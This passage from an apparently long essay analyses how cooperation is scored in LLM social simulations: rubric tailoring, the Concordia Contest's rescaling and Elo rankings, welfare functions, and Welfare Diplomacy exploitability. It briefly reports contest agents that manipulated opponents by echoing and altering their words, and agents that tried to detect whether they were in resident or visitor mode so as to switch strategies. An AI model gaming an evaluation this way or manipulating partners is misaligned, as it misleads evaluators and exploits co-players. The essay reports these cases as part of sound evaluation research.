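Even the right label may not determine the score. In Chicken, joint cooperation gives the highest total payoff only if 2*R* is greater than *T* + *S*, and the order of the payoffs doesn't determine whether it is. Cobben and colleagues found that joint cooperation was the only best outcome in 61% of their Chicken scenarios and tied for best in 33%. In the other 6%, the total was higher if only one side gave way. A scoring rule for Chicken therefore needs the actual payoff values.

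### How far to tailor the rule

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat general principles and case-specific criteria as the same kind of thing at different levels of detail. The price-fixing sellers show what changes from one level to the next:

| Degree of tailoring | What the designer writes for each scenario | How it might apply to the apple sellers |
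|---|---|---|
| One rubric for everything | Nothing | "The agent worked well with others" |
| Fixed rubric with individual goals | A goal for each character | "Your goal is to sell apples for at least 2 coins" |
| Case-specific criteria | A checklist | "The agent refused to fix prices with the other seller" |
| Separate formula | The quantities and the arithmetic | The gains of sellers and buyers, added together |

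SOTOPIA's rubric belongs in the second row. Zhou and colleagues score every scenario on the same seven dimensions but give each character a private goal, such as a target price, so only the goal completion dimension is fitted to the scenario. An agent that reveals a secret can only lose points on the secret dimension. This rule suits Werewolf better than a reconciliation between friends. Zhou and colleagues note that revealing a secret can build trust, but an agent that does so can earn points for it only on another dimension, such as relationship.

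Case-specific criteria have become common in medicine and science. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts the general criterion that an answer should include all relevant clinical facts with the specific criterion that it should give the acetaminophen dose for a 50 kg user. A model can check the specific criterion without first working out which facts are relevant.

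Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such criteria to train a small language model. For each question, a stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, and a judge model used them to reward the answers. In one version, the reward is

*r* = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*,

where *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wⱼ* is that criterion's weight. In another, the judge reads the criteria and gives a single overall mark. The second version did better overall, and the table shows its results on 1,000 medical conversations, alongside two methods that used no criteria. A reference answer is a model answer written by an expert or a stronger system.

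| What the judge had when giving rewards | Trained model's score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a list of criteria each added about 8 points, and criteria based on a reference answer added 12. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than case-specific criteria because it omitted what particular questions required. The medical test uses case-specific criteria, which may favour models trained on them. But those models also scored up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science exam than models trained on plain ratings.

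Gunjal and colleagues tested only medicine and science, where an expert can write down a good answer in advance. A negotiation has no reference answer, because the right move depends on what the other side has just done. The 32.0% row is therefore probably the closest guide to what designers of social simulations could expect, though even that requires a large extrapolation.

A separate formula for each scenario is the most tailored option. The Concordia Contest comes close, with scoring that Smith and colleagues call "highly contextual to each environment".

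### What tailoring costs

The more closely a rule fits a scenario, the more it depends on its author's idea of good conduct. Smith and colleagues openly accept this. The contest's designers decide beforehand which strategies count as cooperative in each scenario, so they don't have to compare one person's welfare with another's. This works if most people would agree with the designers, as they probably would about keeping a promise, but it works less well for a strike, where people may disagree about what counts as cooperative.

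Criteria can fit a case badly even when experts write them. MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, marks answers to ethical dilemmas against criteria that professional philosophers wrote for each case. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that 44% of these criteria break the test's own requirement that they be general enough. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote the faulty criteria and marked the same answers again, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. They also had 11 models write criteria for the dilemmas. On 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, considerations that only the models listed outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by 2.26 to 1. A low mark may therefore mean only that the answer raised different considerations from the ones the criteria's author had in mind.

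The weights in a scoring rule also reflect its author's view. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that when a rule adds up fixed points, different patterns of success can earn the same reward. SOTOPIA's average has the same weakness. In the weighted version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, an essential criterion counts 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, so a striker could make up for breaking a promise (essential) by telling everybody the date (important) and staying polite (optional). Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the importance labels made little difference to their results, but in a strike, one broken promise can decide whether it succeeds.

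Each rule also needs its own validation. Correcting for a scorer's mistakes about whether a deal took place could take about 640 labelled episodes for a single agent. Ten scenarios with ten different rules would then take 6,400 episodes. At SOTOPIA's pace of 10 to 15 minutes per episode, one rater would need about 1,070 to 1,600 hours to label them.

Substitutes for human labels and expert-written rubrics are risky. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. A rubric can also resemble an expert's and still be a poor substitute for it. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, rubrics written by the model Qwen3.8-27B overlapped moderately with expert rubrics and produced scores that correlated with theirs. But revising answers to satisfy the model's rubrics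 did not improve their scores on the expert rubrics.

Somebody has to write a rule for each new scenario, and writing the criteria can cost far more than applying them. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training experiment with 402 prompts and an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria for each, or about 3,000 in all. Running the judge model cost only about $12. Models can write criteria too, but *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that without relevant examples they tend to produce generic and under-specified ones. Scores under different rules also have no common unit, so 0.6 for a strike and 0.6 for a sale don't mean the same thing, even after dividing by the total weight to put all scores between 0 and 1.

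### The case for one general rubric

The three pairs show that a good verdict depends on context, but not that the written rule has to change with it. Judges apply a general standard such as "reasonable care" to both surgeons and lorry drivers, and work out what it requires of each. A language model could likewise score whether an agent pursued gains that everybody affected could reasonably accept. A capable model might then penalise the price-fixers, excuse the wolf and recognise that Maeve had no reason to keep conceding.

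Such a rubric avoids most of the problems with tailoring. It applies to a new scenario immediately, and its designers can't adjust it after seeing which agents do well. Like SOTOPIA's rubric, it covers conduct that nobody foresaw. People would still need to test it across many kinds of scenario, but they would be testing one rule instead of dozens.

Better models strengthen this argument. Gunjal and colleagues found that case-specific criteria helped small judges most, and the judge in their training experiments was GPT-4o mini, now well out of date. Their comparison with a fixed list may therefore exaggerate how much a current model needs the extra guidance. Zhu and Lazar found that three leading models, when asked to write marking criteria for a moral dilemma, covered 84% to 89% of the points in the philosophers' criteria. The same models' answers to the dilemma scored only 68% to 72% against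 those criteria. Models seem able to identify more of the relevant considerations than they mention unprompted, so it may help to have the scorer list what matters in a scenario before it reads the transcript. The failure of Qwen's rubrics is a reason to check such lists before relying on them.

A general rubric can't supply missing facts. A scorer that doesn't know what Maeve's apples cost can't tell a fair concession from a ruinous one. Designers could keep one general standard and give the scorer a short file of facts for each scenario, such as costs, promises and who is affected. Shan and Shao describe existing training systems that similarly mix universal and case-specific criteria. For the apple sellers, the file would list the ten buyers and what they would pay. For the strike, the designer would also have to decide how much the boss's losses count.

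## The Concordia Contest: a separate scoring rule for each scenario

The organisers of the Concordia Contest chose the most tailored kind of scoring. They built five kinds of social world, each with its own scoring rule, and then had to combine the scores into one ranking. The contest ran from September to November 2024. Smith and colleagues report that 197 people took part and 25 teams entered an agent for the final evaluation. According to NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest*, the organisers planned to score entrants on how skilfully their agents cooperated, particularly with new co-players in scenarios the teams had not seen.

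### How the contest worked

All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google. Each team wrote only the code around it, which controls what the model reads before it acts. Smith and colleagues write an agent's strategy as π = LLM(*f*(*o*)), where *o* is what the character observes and *f* is the team's code. The third-place team had the model give each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10, and its agent took the action with the smallest expected loss. The winner, Taehun Cha of Korea University, had the model look for common ground between the other characters while also considering its own expected profit. A cap on model calls per step kept richer teams from buying an advantage.

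All teams used the same model, Gemma, which made the comparison between them fairer but also made the results depend on that model. The organisers chose Gemma partly for its price, and today's leading models are far more capable. The scores therefore measure how much cooperation good prompting could get from a weak model in 2024.

During the development phase, teams could test an agent once a day on public scenarios and see its score. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios from the same five substrates, but the organisers changed the time, the place, the number of players and the co-players. Teams didn't know which character their agent would play, or that character's memories and personality.

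In each scenario, the submitted agent met background players written by the organisers, such as naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent form the majority, and in visitor mode the background players do. In a strike with five workers, for example, resident mode might put four copies of the agent with a background worker who keeps turning up for work, to test whether the four hold together. Visitor mode might put one copy with four background workers who are already striking, to test whether it notices the strike and joins in. Most of the background players were open to cooperation, but the final evaluation included some who weren't, to test whether agents would let themselves be exploited.

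### What counted as doing well

Smith and colleagues describe a good outcome for each substrate but give no scoring formulas. The contest used version 1.8.9 of the Concordia library, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025) reproduces the release notes for that version and for earlier and later ones. The notes name some of the scoring code but don't explain how it works, so the last column of this table is partly inferred from those names.

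| Substrate | A good outcome | Likely basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants discuss strategy before each of several small games (Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt) and then cooperate | A payoff for each choice, depending on how many others cooperate |
| Pub Coordination | Friends end up in the same pub, preferably one they like, even if a pub closes unexpectedly | A payoff for choosing the same pub as one's friends |
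| Haggling | Merchants agree on prices that leave both sides better off | Each merchant's gain from the item and price they settle on |
| Labor Collective Action | Enough workers strike to win higher wages for everybody | A payoff for striking or working, depending on how many strike |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages agree on a defence against raiders, win over their own villagers and keep their promises | A record of the agreement and of what each village contributes |

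Small changes to such formulas can greatly change a player's score. On 3 September 2024, less than two weeks before the contest opened, the developers changed a rule that divided rewards by the number of players. The new version divided them by the sum of a player's positive relationships, which fits the pub scenarios. Suppose Alice is one of five players and has two friends, who both join her at the pub. If each friend counts for 1, the old rule gives her 2/5, or 0.4, and the new one gives her 2/2, or 1.

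Smith and colleagues describe the score in three ways. In their formal protocol, it is the proportion of players who follow jointly cooperative strategies. In their account of the contest, they say both that it is based on each agent's individual return and that the language-model reward model assigns it.

All three descriptions could fit the same calculation. The release notes mention payoffs based on a Schelling diagram, which plots what a player earns by cooperating and by not cooperating against the number of other players who cooperate. To score a strike this way, a model could identify who went on strike, and code could then count the strikers and look up each worker's payoff.

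The organisers' choice of which number to use as the score still matters. Suppose each of the five workers earns 1 coin for every worker on strike, because a bigger strike wins a bigger raise. Anyone who works that day earns an extra 2 coins.

| What happens | Focal worker's return | Proportion on strike |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody strikes | 5 | 1.0 |
| Only the focal worker keeps working | 6 | 0.8 |
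| Nobody strikes | 2 | 0 |
| Only the focal worker strikes | 1 | 0.2 |

A player gets the highest individual return by working while everybody else strikes, but the proportion is highest when all five strike. The proportion also depends heavily on the co-players. A visitor that works while four background players strike scores 0.8, whereas one that strikes alone scores 0.2.

Smith and colleagues respond that they built the scenarios to elicit cooperation, so an agent usually loses more by defecting than it gains. In the strike, this holds if the other workers respond to a defection. If the focal worker defects on the first day and this makes everybody give up on the second, the worker earns 6 + 2 = 8 coins instead of 5 + 5 = 10. But a worker that strikes on the first day and defects on the last earns 5 + 6 = 11. The two measures therefore agree only while the others still have time to respond.

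### What the model decided and what the code computed

According to Ecosyste.ms, the developers added a function for getting scores in June 2024, along with changes to the code for Schelling diagrams. Calculating the payoffs of a strike therefore probably didn't require a language model. A later bug fix suggests that this code worked directly on the agents' own words. Until 19 October, the payoff component crashed if the text of an agent's action contained a colon followed by a space.

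The component that tracked characters' possessions instead prompted a language model to reason about how events had changed them. In September the developers added an optional setting that prevented the component from increasing the amount of any item, perhaps because the model had been giving characters goods they hadn't acquired in the simulation.

The paper and the release notes don't make clear exactly what the model did and what the code did in each substrate. In some scenes, agents may have picked from a fixed list, which leaves little to misread. For example, the notes describe merchants in a version of the haggling game as picking an item and a price. In other scenes, a model may have had to decide whether a speech counted as joining the strike.

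Smith and colleagues also don't name the model behind the game master or the reward model. The checklist attached to their paper lists access to Gemma 2 9B as the only computing requirement for repeating the experiments, which suggests that Gemma played the characters, ran the world and scored the results. If so, every team had the same scorer and used the same model to write its characters' lines. The scoring could still have favoured some teams, because different prompts produce different styles of speech.

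### Putting fourteen scenarios on one scale

To compare scores that have no common unit, Smith and colleagues rescaled them in each scenario by the formula

*s*′ = (*s* − min)/(max − min),

where *s* is the raw score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in that scenario. This method, called min-max rescaling, puts every score between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues say that it makes scores directly comparable across scenarios and agents, but that goes too far. The scores now have the same end points, but a difference of 0.1 may be trivial in one scenario and very hard to achieve in another.

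Suppose two agents, X and Y, play two scenarios, A and B. Y has the higher average when scores are scaled using each scenario's theoretical limits. But every agent in the contest scores between 0.4 and 0.6 in scenario A. If the organisers use 0.4 and 0.6 as the limits for A instead, X has the higher average.

| Agent | A, theoretical limits | A, range that agents reach | B | Average with theoretical limits | Average with A rescaled |
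|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.275 |

Neither agent has behaved differently. X leads by 0.20 in A, and Y leads by 0.25 in B. Rescaling A by a range of width *w* turns X's lead into 0.20/*w*, which exceeds 0.25 when *w* is below 0.8. The winner would therefore change even if the organisers found that only the lowest tenth and highest fifth of A's theoretical range were unreachable, since *w* would then be 0.7.

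Theoretical limits have the advantage of not depending on who enters. If the range came from the agents' results, two new entrants scoring 0 and 0.9 in scenario A would widen it to 0.9 and put Y back in front, by 0.497 to 0.483. The earlier Melting Pot contest avoided this by taking its limits from baseline players, but the ranking then depended on which baselines the organisers had. However, a scenario in which no agent can get near its theoretical limits has little influence on the average.

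The theoretical maximum may also be a strange target for cooperation. In the one-day strike, a worker's return can be anything from 1 to 6 coins. Full cooperation earns 5 coins, which rescales to 0.8, and only an agent that exploits its colleagues can score 1. The limit is lower in haggling. Maeve and Linnea have a gain of 2 coins to divide if they make a deal. If 0 stands for no deal and 1 for taking the whole gain, their scores add up to 1 at any price between 1 and 3 coins, so their average can't be higher than 0.5, however well they cooperate. If the contest's scores were individual returns, cooperation therefore couldn't have closed all of the distance between the agents' results and 1.

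Smith and colleagues also replaced any score of minus infinity with the theoretical minimum. They don't explain what produced such scores. If crashed runs produced them, a crash counted the same as the worst possible behaviour.

### Ranking agents by who beat whom

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, the call for entries, the organisers promised a ranking by average returns. In the end they relied mainly on Elo ratings, which come from chess, because random settings within each substrate made the raw scores hard to compare. An Elo rating uses only wins and losses. When agents with ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂ meet, the first agent's expected result is

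*E* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a loss 0. An agent that does better than expected gains points, and one that does worse loses them. Here a win can simply mean getting a higher score than another agent in the same scenario. X beats Y in scenario A and loses to Y in scenario B, so the two come out level, whatever the limits.

Ignoring margins solves the problem of units, but it means that an agent that narrowly loses a scenario drops as many points as one that does terribly. Elo doesn't remove luck either, because an agent that loses after getting harder random settings still drops points. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo can be noisy when agents are close together, as many of these were. In the evaluation phase, the top agent, MegaMind, had a rating of 1588, and a ready-made baseline, rational_agent, had 1477. On the usual Elo scale, MegaMind would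 be expected to beat the baseline about 65% of the time. The top five submissions went through to a final against each other, with the baseline as a sixth player. Only 4 points separated fifth place from sixth, which corresponds to an expected score of 50.6% for the higher-rated agent.

Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents with voting rules, which treat scenarios as voters and agents as candidates. Under Copeland's method, an agent earns a point for every rival it beats in a majority of scenarios, and half a point for a tie. Majorities can form a circle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Ranked pairs accepts the clearest majorities first and skips any that would complete a circle. Iterative maximal lotteries finds a random mix of agents that no single rival would beat on average, ranks the agents in that mix at the top, and repeats this with the rest. An experimental version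 holds a separate election for every run, without first averaging the runs of a scenario.

The table gives the ranks of the six finalists, with ties in Smith and colleagues' order. The first five columns of ranks cover 26 agents in the evaluation phase. In the final, all three voting rules produced the same order.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Run by run | Final, Elo | Final, voting |
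|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal (winner) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 5 | 6 |

The eventual winner ranked anywhere from 2nd to 13th in the evaluation phase, depending on the ranking method. It would have missed the final if the organisers had chosen the finalists by ranked pairs or run by run. Another agent, xaurish_v2v_agent, came seventh on Elo and missed the final, but would have qualified under Copeland's method or maximal lotteries. Only MegaMind stayed in the top three under all five methods.

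MegaMind then came last in the final on Elo, behind the baseline. The voting rules put it fourth, and its Copeland score implies that it beat the baseline head to head. It could still rank below the baseline on Elo because Copeland's method counts a narrow majority as a full win, while Elo also reflects how often an agent loses to everybody else. MegaMind had earlier led when playing with background players, and it may have been less suited to the strong agents from other teams in the final. With so few finalists, the drop could also be partly chance.

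Every method gave the same top three places in the final. This makes Cha's win more convincing than the winner's earlier ranks suggest, although Cha beat only five opponents.

### What the agents achieved

The average rescaled score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Scores varied widely between scenarios. In several, the agents averaged more than half of the theoretical maximum, and in one they came close to 90%. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is considerable room for progress. The small standard error doesn't account for mistakes by the scorer or the choice of limits. If 0.426 is a proportion of cooperative players, cooperation failed more often than it succeeded, but if it is an average return, it could include some very successful bargaining.

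The baseline is easier to interpret because it was scored the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 post, *Concordia Contest*, reports that 15 submissions did better than the organisers' best baseline, which matches the Elo table, where rational_agent is 16th. When Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences in scenario difficulty, only five agents were clearly better than the baseline. Most of the others were about as good or significantly worse. Most teams therefore gained little or no measurable advantage over an agent that came with the library, despite months of work on prompts and memory.

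To find out what made scenarios hard, Smith and colleagues labelled each substrate with the skills it seemed to require. They did this before the contest began, so the results couldn't influence the labels. Scores were lower on substrates labelled as requiring persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour or coordination. Each of these requirements lowered an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

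Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the test measures the skills it should. But with only five substrates, it's hard to separate the effect of a skill from the effect of the substrate. The label for following conventions applies only to Reality Show, the one for coordination only to Pub Coordination, and the one for persuasion to every substrate except Haggling. Low scores in Reality Show could mean that Gemma's characters are bad at following conventions, or that the theoretical maximum there is unusually hard to reach. A fairer test would compare scenarios that have the same formula and limits but differ in whether they require persuasion.

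Smith and colleagues also estimated a profile of abilities for individual agents, using only the labels that already went with lower scores. The best agents differed from the baseline most in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The profiles predicted new scores reasonably well for some agents, but for others they were less accurate than guessing the agent's average score.

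### Problems that the contestants reported

Several contestants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that teams had fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. This is plausible, because a team could submit an agent every day, look at the leaderboard and keep whatever worked. Such overfitting would be discouraging, since the held-out scenarios posed the same five kinds of problem in new settings. However, a drop from 0.6 to 0.4 wouldn't by itself prove that an agent had cooperated less well, because some of the new co-players were uncooperative and each scenario had its own scoring limits.

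The test also changed during the contest. In a survey of 20 teams, contestants complained about changes to the evaluation model, which disrupted the baselines they used to judge their progress. Smith and colleagues don't specify whether this model ran the agents, scored them, or both. According to the release notes, the developers added State Formation on 19 October, about a month before the final deadline. On 13 November, six days before that deadline, they fixed an error that had hidden outcomes from some players, which could keep an agent from learning that a strike had failed.

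Gemma sometimes produced output unrelated to the task, and characters would promise one thing in conversation and then do another. Some low scores may therefore reflect incoherent output rather than selfish choices.

A few teams designed their agents around the structure of the test. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself so that it could cooperate with them, and Sherlock switched strategies depending on whether it appeared to be in resident or visitor mode. Recognising copies helps when they are in the majority, but not when the agent meets strangers. Neither team did well, finishing 20th and 23rd on Elo.

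Contestants also complained that the measures, including Elo, sometimes departed from intuitive ideas of cooperation. One team designed its agent to manipulate opponents by echoing and altering what they had said, and described the contest as a zero-sum environment. The scenarios aren't zero-sum, but the ranking could be. Suppose Linnea makes Maeve a final offer of 1.25 coins, which would earn Maeve 0.25 coins and Linnea 1.75. Maeve earns more by accepting. But if an Elo rating compares the two merchants' scores, accepting counts as a loss for Maeve and refusing as a draw, so she gets a better rating by refusing a deal that benefits them both. This problem doesn't arise when agents play separate episodes against background players, as they did in the evaluation phase. It could have arisen in the final, where submitted agents met each other, but Smith and colleagues don't explain which scores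 they compared there.

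## Individual success and social welfare as targets of the score

If a rating can reward Maeve for refusing a deal that benefits both merchants, it measures whether she beat Linnea. A cooperation score could instead measure how well the agent did for itself, how well everybody did, or whether the agent behaved cooperatively. These measures can give different results even within a single episode.

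Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol would each pick 3 apples if nobody cleaned the river. Alice and Bob agree to spend the morning cleaning it. Alice does her share, but Bob goes back to the orchard as soon as she turns away. Carol never hears about the plan. The crop recovers enough for Alice to pick 2 apples and for Bob and Carol to pick 9 each.

Bob did very well for himself, and Alice did worse than if nobody had cleaned. The group did well, harvesting 20 apples instead of 9. But Bob broke his promise, and only Alice cooperated. A scorer told to "rate Bob" could reasonably give him a high mark for his harvest, the same mark as everybody else for the group's harvest, or a low mark for his conduct.

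Individual return matters most to somebody who wants an agent to act on their behalf. Social welfare measures how well all the parties in an episode did together, so it can't separate Bob's contribution from Alice's and gives him credit for her work. Conduct is closest to what people usually mean by cooperation, and luck affects it least. Alice's conduct would have been just as good even if a flood had ruined the crop. However, somebody has to decide which conduct counts as cooperative.

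### Three measures of welfare

A welfare function turns the payoffs of all the parties into one number. For two people with payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂, three common choices are:

- the sum, *u*₁ + *u*₂, which economists call utilitarian welfare
- the minimum, min(*u*₁, *u*₂), which depends only on the worse-off person and is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls
- the Nash product, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the disagreement points, usually what each person gets if they fail to agree

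Suppose outcome A gives two merchants 8 and 2 coins, outcome B gives them 5 and 4, and both get 0 without a deal. The last three columns of the table show the same outcomes with the second merchant's gains recorded in pence, at ten pence to the coin.

| Measure | A: (8, 2) | B: (5, 4) | Better outcome | A: (8, 20) | B: (5, 40) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 9 | A | 28 | 45 | B |
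| Nash product | 16 | 20 | B | 160 | 200 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 | B | 8 | 5 | A |

The change of units reverses the ranking under both the sum and the minimum, but it multiplies both Nash products by ten, so their order stays the same.

The Nash product depends on the disagreement points instead. If the first merchant could get 4 coins elsewhere, A would score (8 − 4) × 2 = 8 and B would score (5 − 4) × 4 = 4, so A would rank higher. The product also fails when people end up below their disagreement points. If both are 3 coins worse off than they would be without a deal, multiplying −3 by −3 gives a welfare of 9.

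The choice of function doesn't always matter. Cobben and colleagues compared all three on their scenarios, measuring the Nash product from each player's lowest payoff. The functions picked the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios and differed only in Chicken, where the product and the minimum favoured only joint cooperation even when the sum gave a tie. But those games are symmetric, so both players face the same choices and payoffs, which isn't true of a boss and five workers or of two merchants with different costs.

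### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Although anyone can convert pence back into coins, there is no agreed way to compare welfare between people. Even equal sums of money may not help two people equally. A coin could buy Linnea her only meal of the day and make no difference to Maeve, so adding their gains assumes something about how much a coin matters to each of them.

Smith and colleagues refer to a long debate about such comparisons, including work by John Harsanyi, Amartya Sen and Daniel Hausman. Harsanyi, an economist, argued in 1955 that if individuals and society both meet certain conditions of rational choice, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. His result doesn't determine the weights. He thought people could compare utilities by imagining themselves in each other's position, with the other person's tastes.

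Sen, also an economist, argued that rough comparisons are sometimes enough. Let *k* be the weight of one unit of the second merchant's gain. The weighted sum is 8 + 2*k* for outcome A and 5 + 4*k* for outcome B, so B is better whenever *k* is above 1.5. People who disagree about whether *k* is 2 or 20 can still agree that B is better.

The philosopher Hausman considered a rule that sets each person's worst possible outcome at 0 and their best at 1. The contest's organisers used the same arithmetic to put scenarios on one scale. Hausman objected that the rule doesn't give a morally acceptable measure of how well off people are. If one apple would satisfy Linnea completely but Maeve wants the whole orchard, the rule treats complete satisfaction as equally valuable for both.

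The designers of a simulation with merchants can declare that a coin is worth the same to everybody in Fruitville. This is a legitimate way to define a game, but the total then depends on that declaration, and a reader who would weight the characters differently has no reason to accept the total as the group's welfare.

### Letting an agent's own return stand for cooperation

Cooperation-eliciting scenarios are meant to avoid this problem. Smith and colleagues define them as scenarios in which an agent can achieve its own goal only by finding and achieving mutual gains. If a scenario meets this definition, a high individual return is evidence of cooperation, and nobody has to weigh Maeve's coins against Linnea's.

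Scoring individual return also rewards an agent for protecting itself, which is another advantage over scoring social welfare, since a group total can reward an agent for giving everything away. Alice's 2 apples could be a fair score if a more skilful cooperator would have got Bob to start cleaning first. But Bob got 9 apples despite breaking his promise, so the morning by the river wasn't cooperation-eliciting unless he loses out for it later.

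Whether the definition holds depends on the co-players. For example, two sellers might each meet three buyers modelled on the contest's background players. An apple costs the seller 1 coin and is worth 3 to the buyer. The hard seller never sells for less than 2.90. The fair seller asks for 2 but accepts any profitable price if the buyer won't raise their offer.

| Buyer | Hard seller's gain | Fair seller's gain | Joint gain with hard seller | Joint gain with fair seller |
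|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive altruist, pays whatever the seller asks | 1.90 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional cooperator, pays at most 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 |
| Stubborn buyer, never offers more than 1.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2 |

With this mix, the fair seller gets the higher return and also creates more value. If a second naive altruist joins the test, the hard seller's average return rises to 0.95 and the fair seller's to only 0.81, even though half of the hard seller's negotiations fail and all of the fair seller's succeed. Individual return therefore tracks cooperation only if the co-players make exploitation unprofitable often enough.

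The uncooperative co-players in the contest's final evaluation deliberately broke the definition, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenarios contained multiple opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. An agent that recognises that its partner will not cooperate and refuses to be exploited shows useful judgement, but its return in that scenario is weak evidence about whether it can achieve mutual gains.

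Some evidence suggests that individual success and social welfare went together in the contest. Smith and colleagues report that agents with higher returns also got better ratings from a language model for traits such as fairness and empathy. However, the model rated them from logs of the episodes and may have rated agents more favorably because they succeeded.

Their formal protocol scores the proportion of players who cooperate, which avoids adding up individual gains. It still contains a value judgement, because it weights every player equally and ignores what their cooperation achieves. If a strike succeeds only when all five workers join, four strikers produce a score of 0.8 even though they each lose a day's pay and gain nothing.

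Cooperation-eliciting scenarios seem a reasonable way to compare agents when the designers have tested the scenarios with hard bargainers and free riders as well as honest cooperators. Without such tests, the designers are assuming that only cooperation succeeds, even against strategies they may not have thought of. Reporting the co-players' returns beside the agent's own would expose some failures. In the sellers' example, it would show that the hard seller's buyers gained almost nothing.

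### Measuring welfare and exploitability separately

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) uses separate measures for how well a group does and how easily a defector can exploit it. It is based on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territories called supply centres. In the standard game, the first player to hold 18 centres wins, so lasting cooperation among all seven is impossible.

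Their version has no winner and ends after a fixed number of years. Each winter, players receive one point for every centre they hold, minus one for every military unit they keep. Players therefore gain by disarming, as long as their neighbours don't attack. The game's program counts the points, so this test doesn't need a language model to score it.

Mukobi and colleagues measured welfare as the seventh root of the Nash product of the seven players' average points per year, with all disagreement points set to zero. If six players average 4 points a year and the seventh gets none, the ordinary average is about 3.4, but the Nash measure is 0 and would stay 0 however many points the other six got.

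For exploitability, they replaced one or two of the seven agents with exploiters. An exploiter plays peacefully until the others have few units left or three years have passed. It then switches to a program trained to conquer territory, and disarms again near the end to collect points. With one exploiter, exploitability is

*E* = (exploiter's points) − (points the same player gets when nobody exploits).

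With two exploiters, *E* is the smaller of their two gains, so it's positive only if both benefit. In each case, Mukobi and colleagues tried several players or pairs and reported the highest value.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher welfare than random play when every player used the same model, but many of the other models did no better than random. A single exploiter could profit at the agents' expense. The agents disarmed beside aggressive neighbours and kept attributing peaceful motives to them long after the attacks began. The welfare results come from only five games per model, and each exploiter or pair of exploiters played one game against each model. The models are now of historical interest only.

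The agents' readiness to disarm raised welfare when they played copies of themselves, but it also made them easy to exploit. A test that measured only welfare would have missed this weakness. High welfare does not require agents to be exploitable. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, early disarmament can be stable if the other players seize the centres of anyone who breaks the arrangement.

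They also acknowledge that their measures don't distinguish cooperation from collusion. The two apple sellers who fixed prices would score well on both measures if the buyers weren't among the players. Their profits would be high, and neither would gain by undercutting the other if each always retaliated.

### When the parties want different kinds of fairness

So far, the designer has chosen the welfare function. The agents may also have one, and theirs may not match. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, studies this case. In one of its games, two players repeatedly choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing.

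| Plan | Average payoffs | Sum | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | (4, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Alternate | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Always Stravinsky | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each measure has a different best plan, and each plan has a decent claim to be the cooperative one.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with a method related to tit-for-tat, in which each agent learns the plan that maximises its welfare function and punishes a partner that departs from it. One group maximised the sum of the two agents' payoffs, and another used a function that penalises inequality. Two agents trained together on the sum averaged 3.97 and 1.01, and two trained together on the other function averaged 2.00 each. When an agent from one group played with an agent from the other, both got 0.00, apparently because each treated its partner's version of cooperation as defection.

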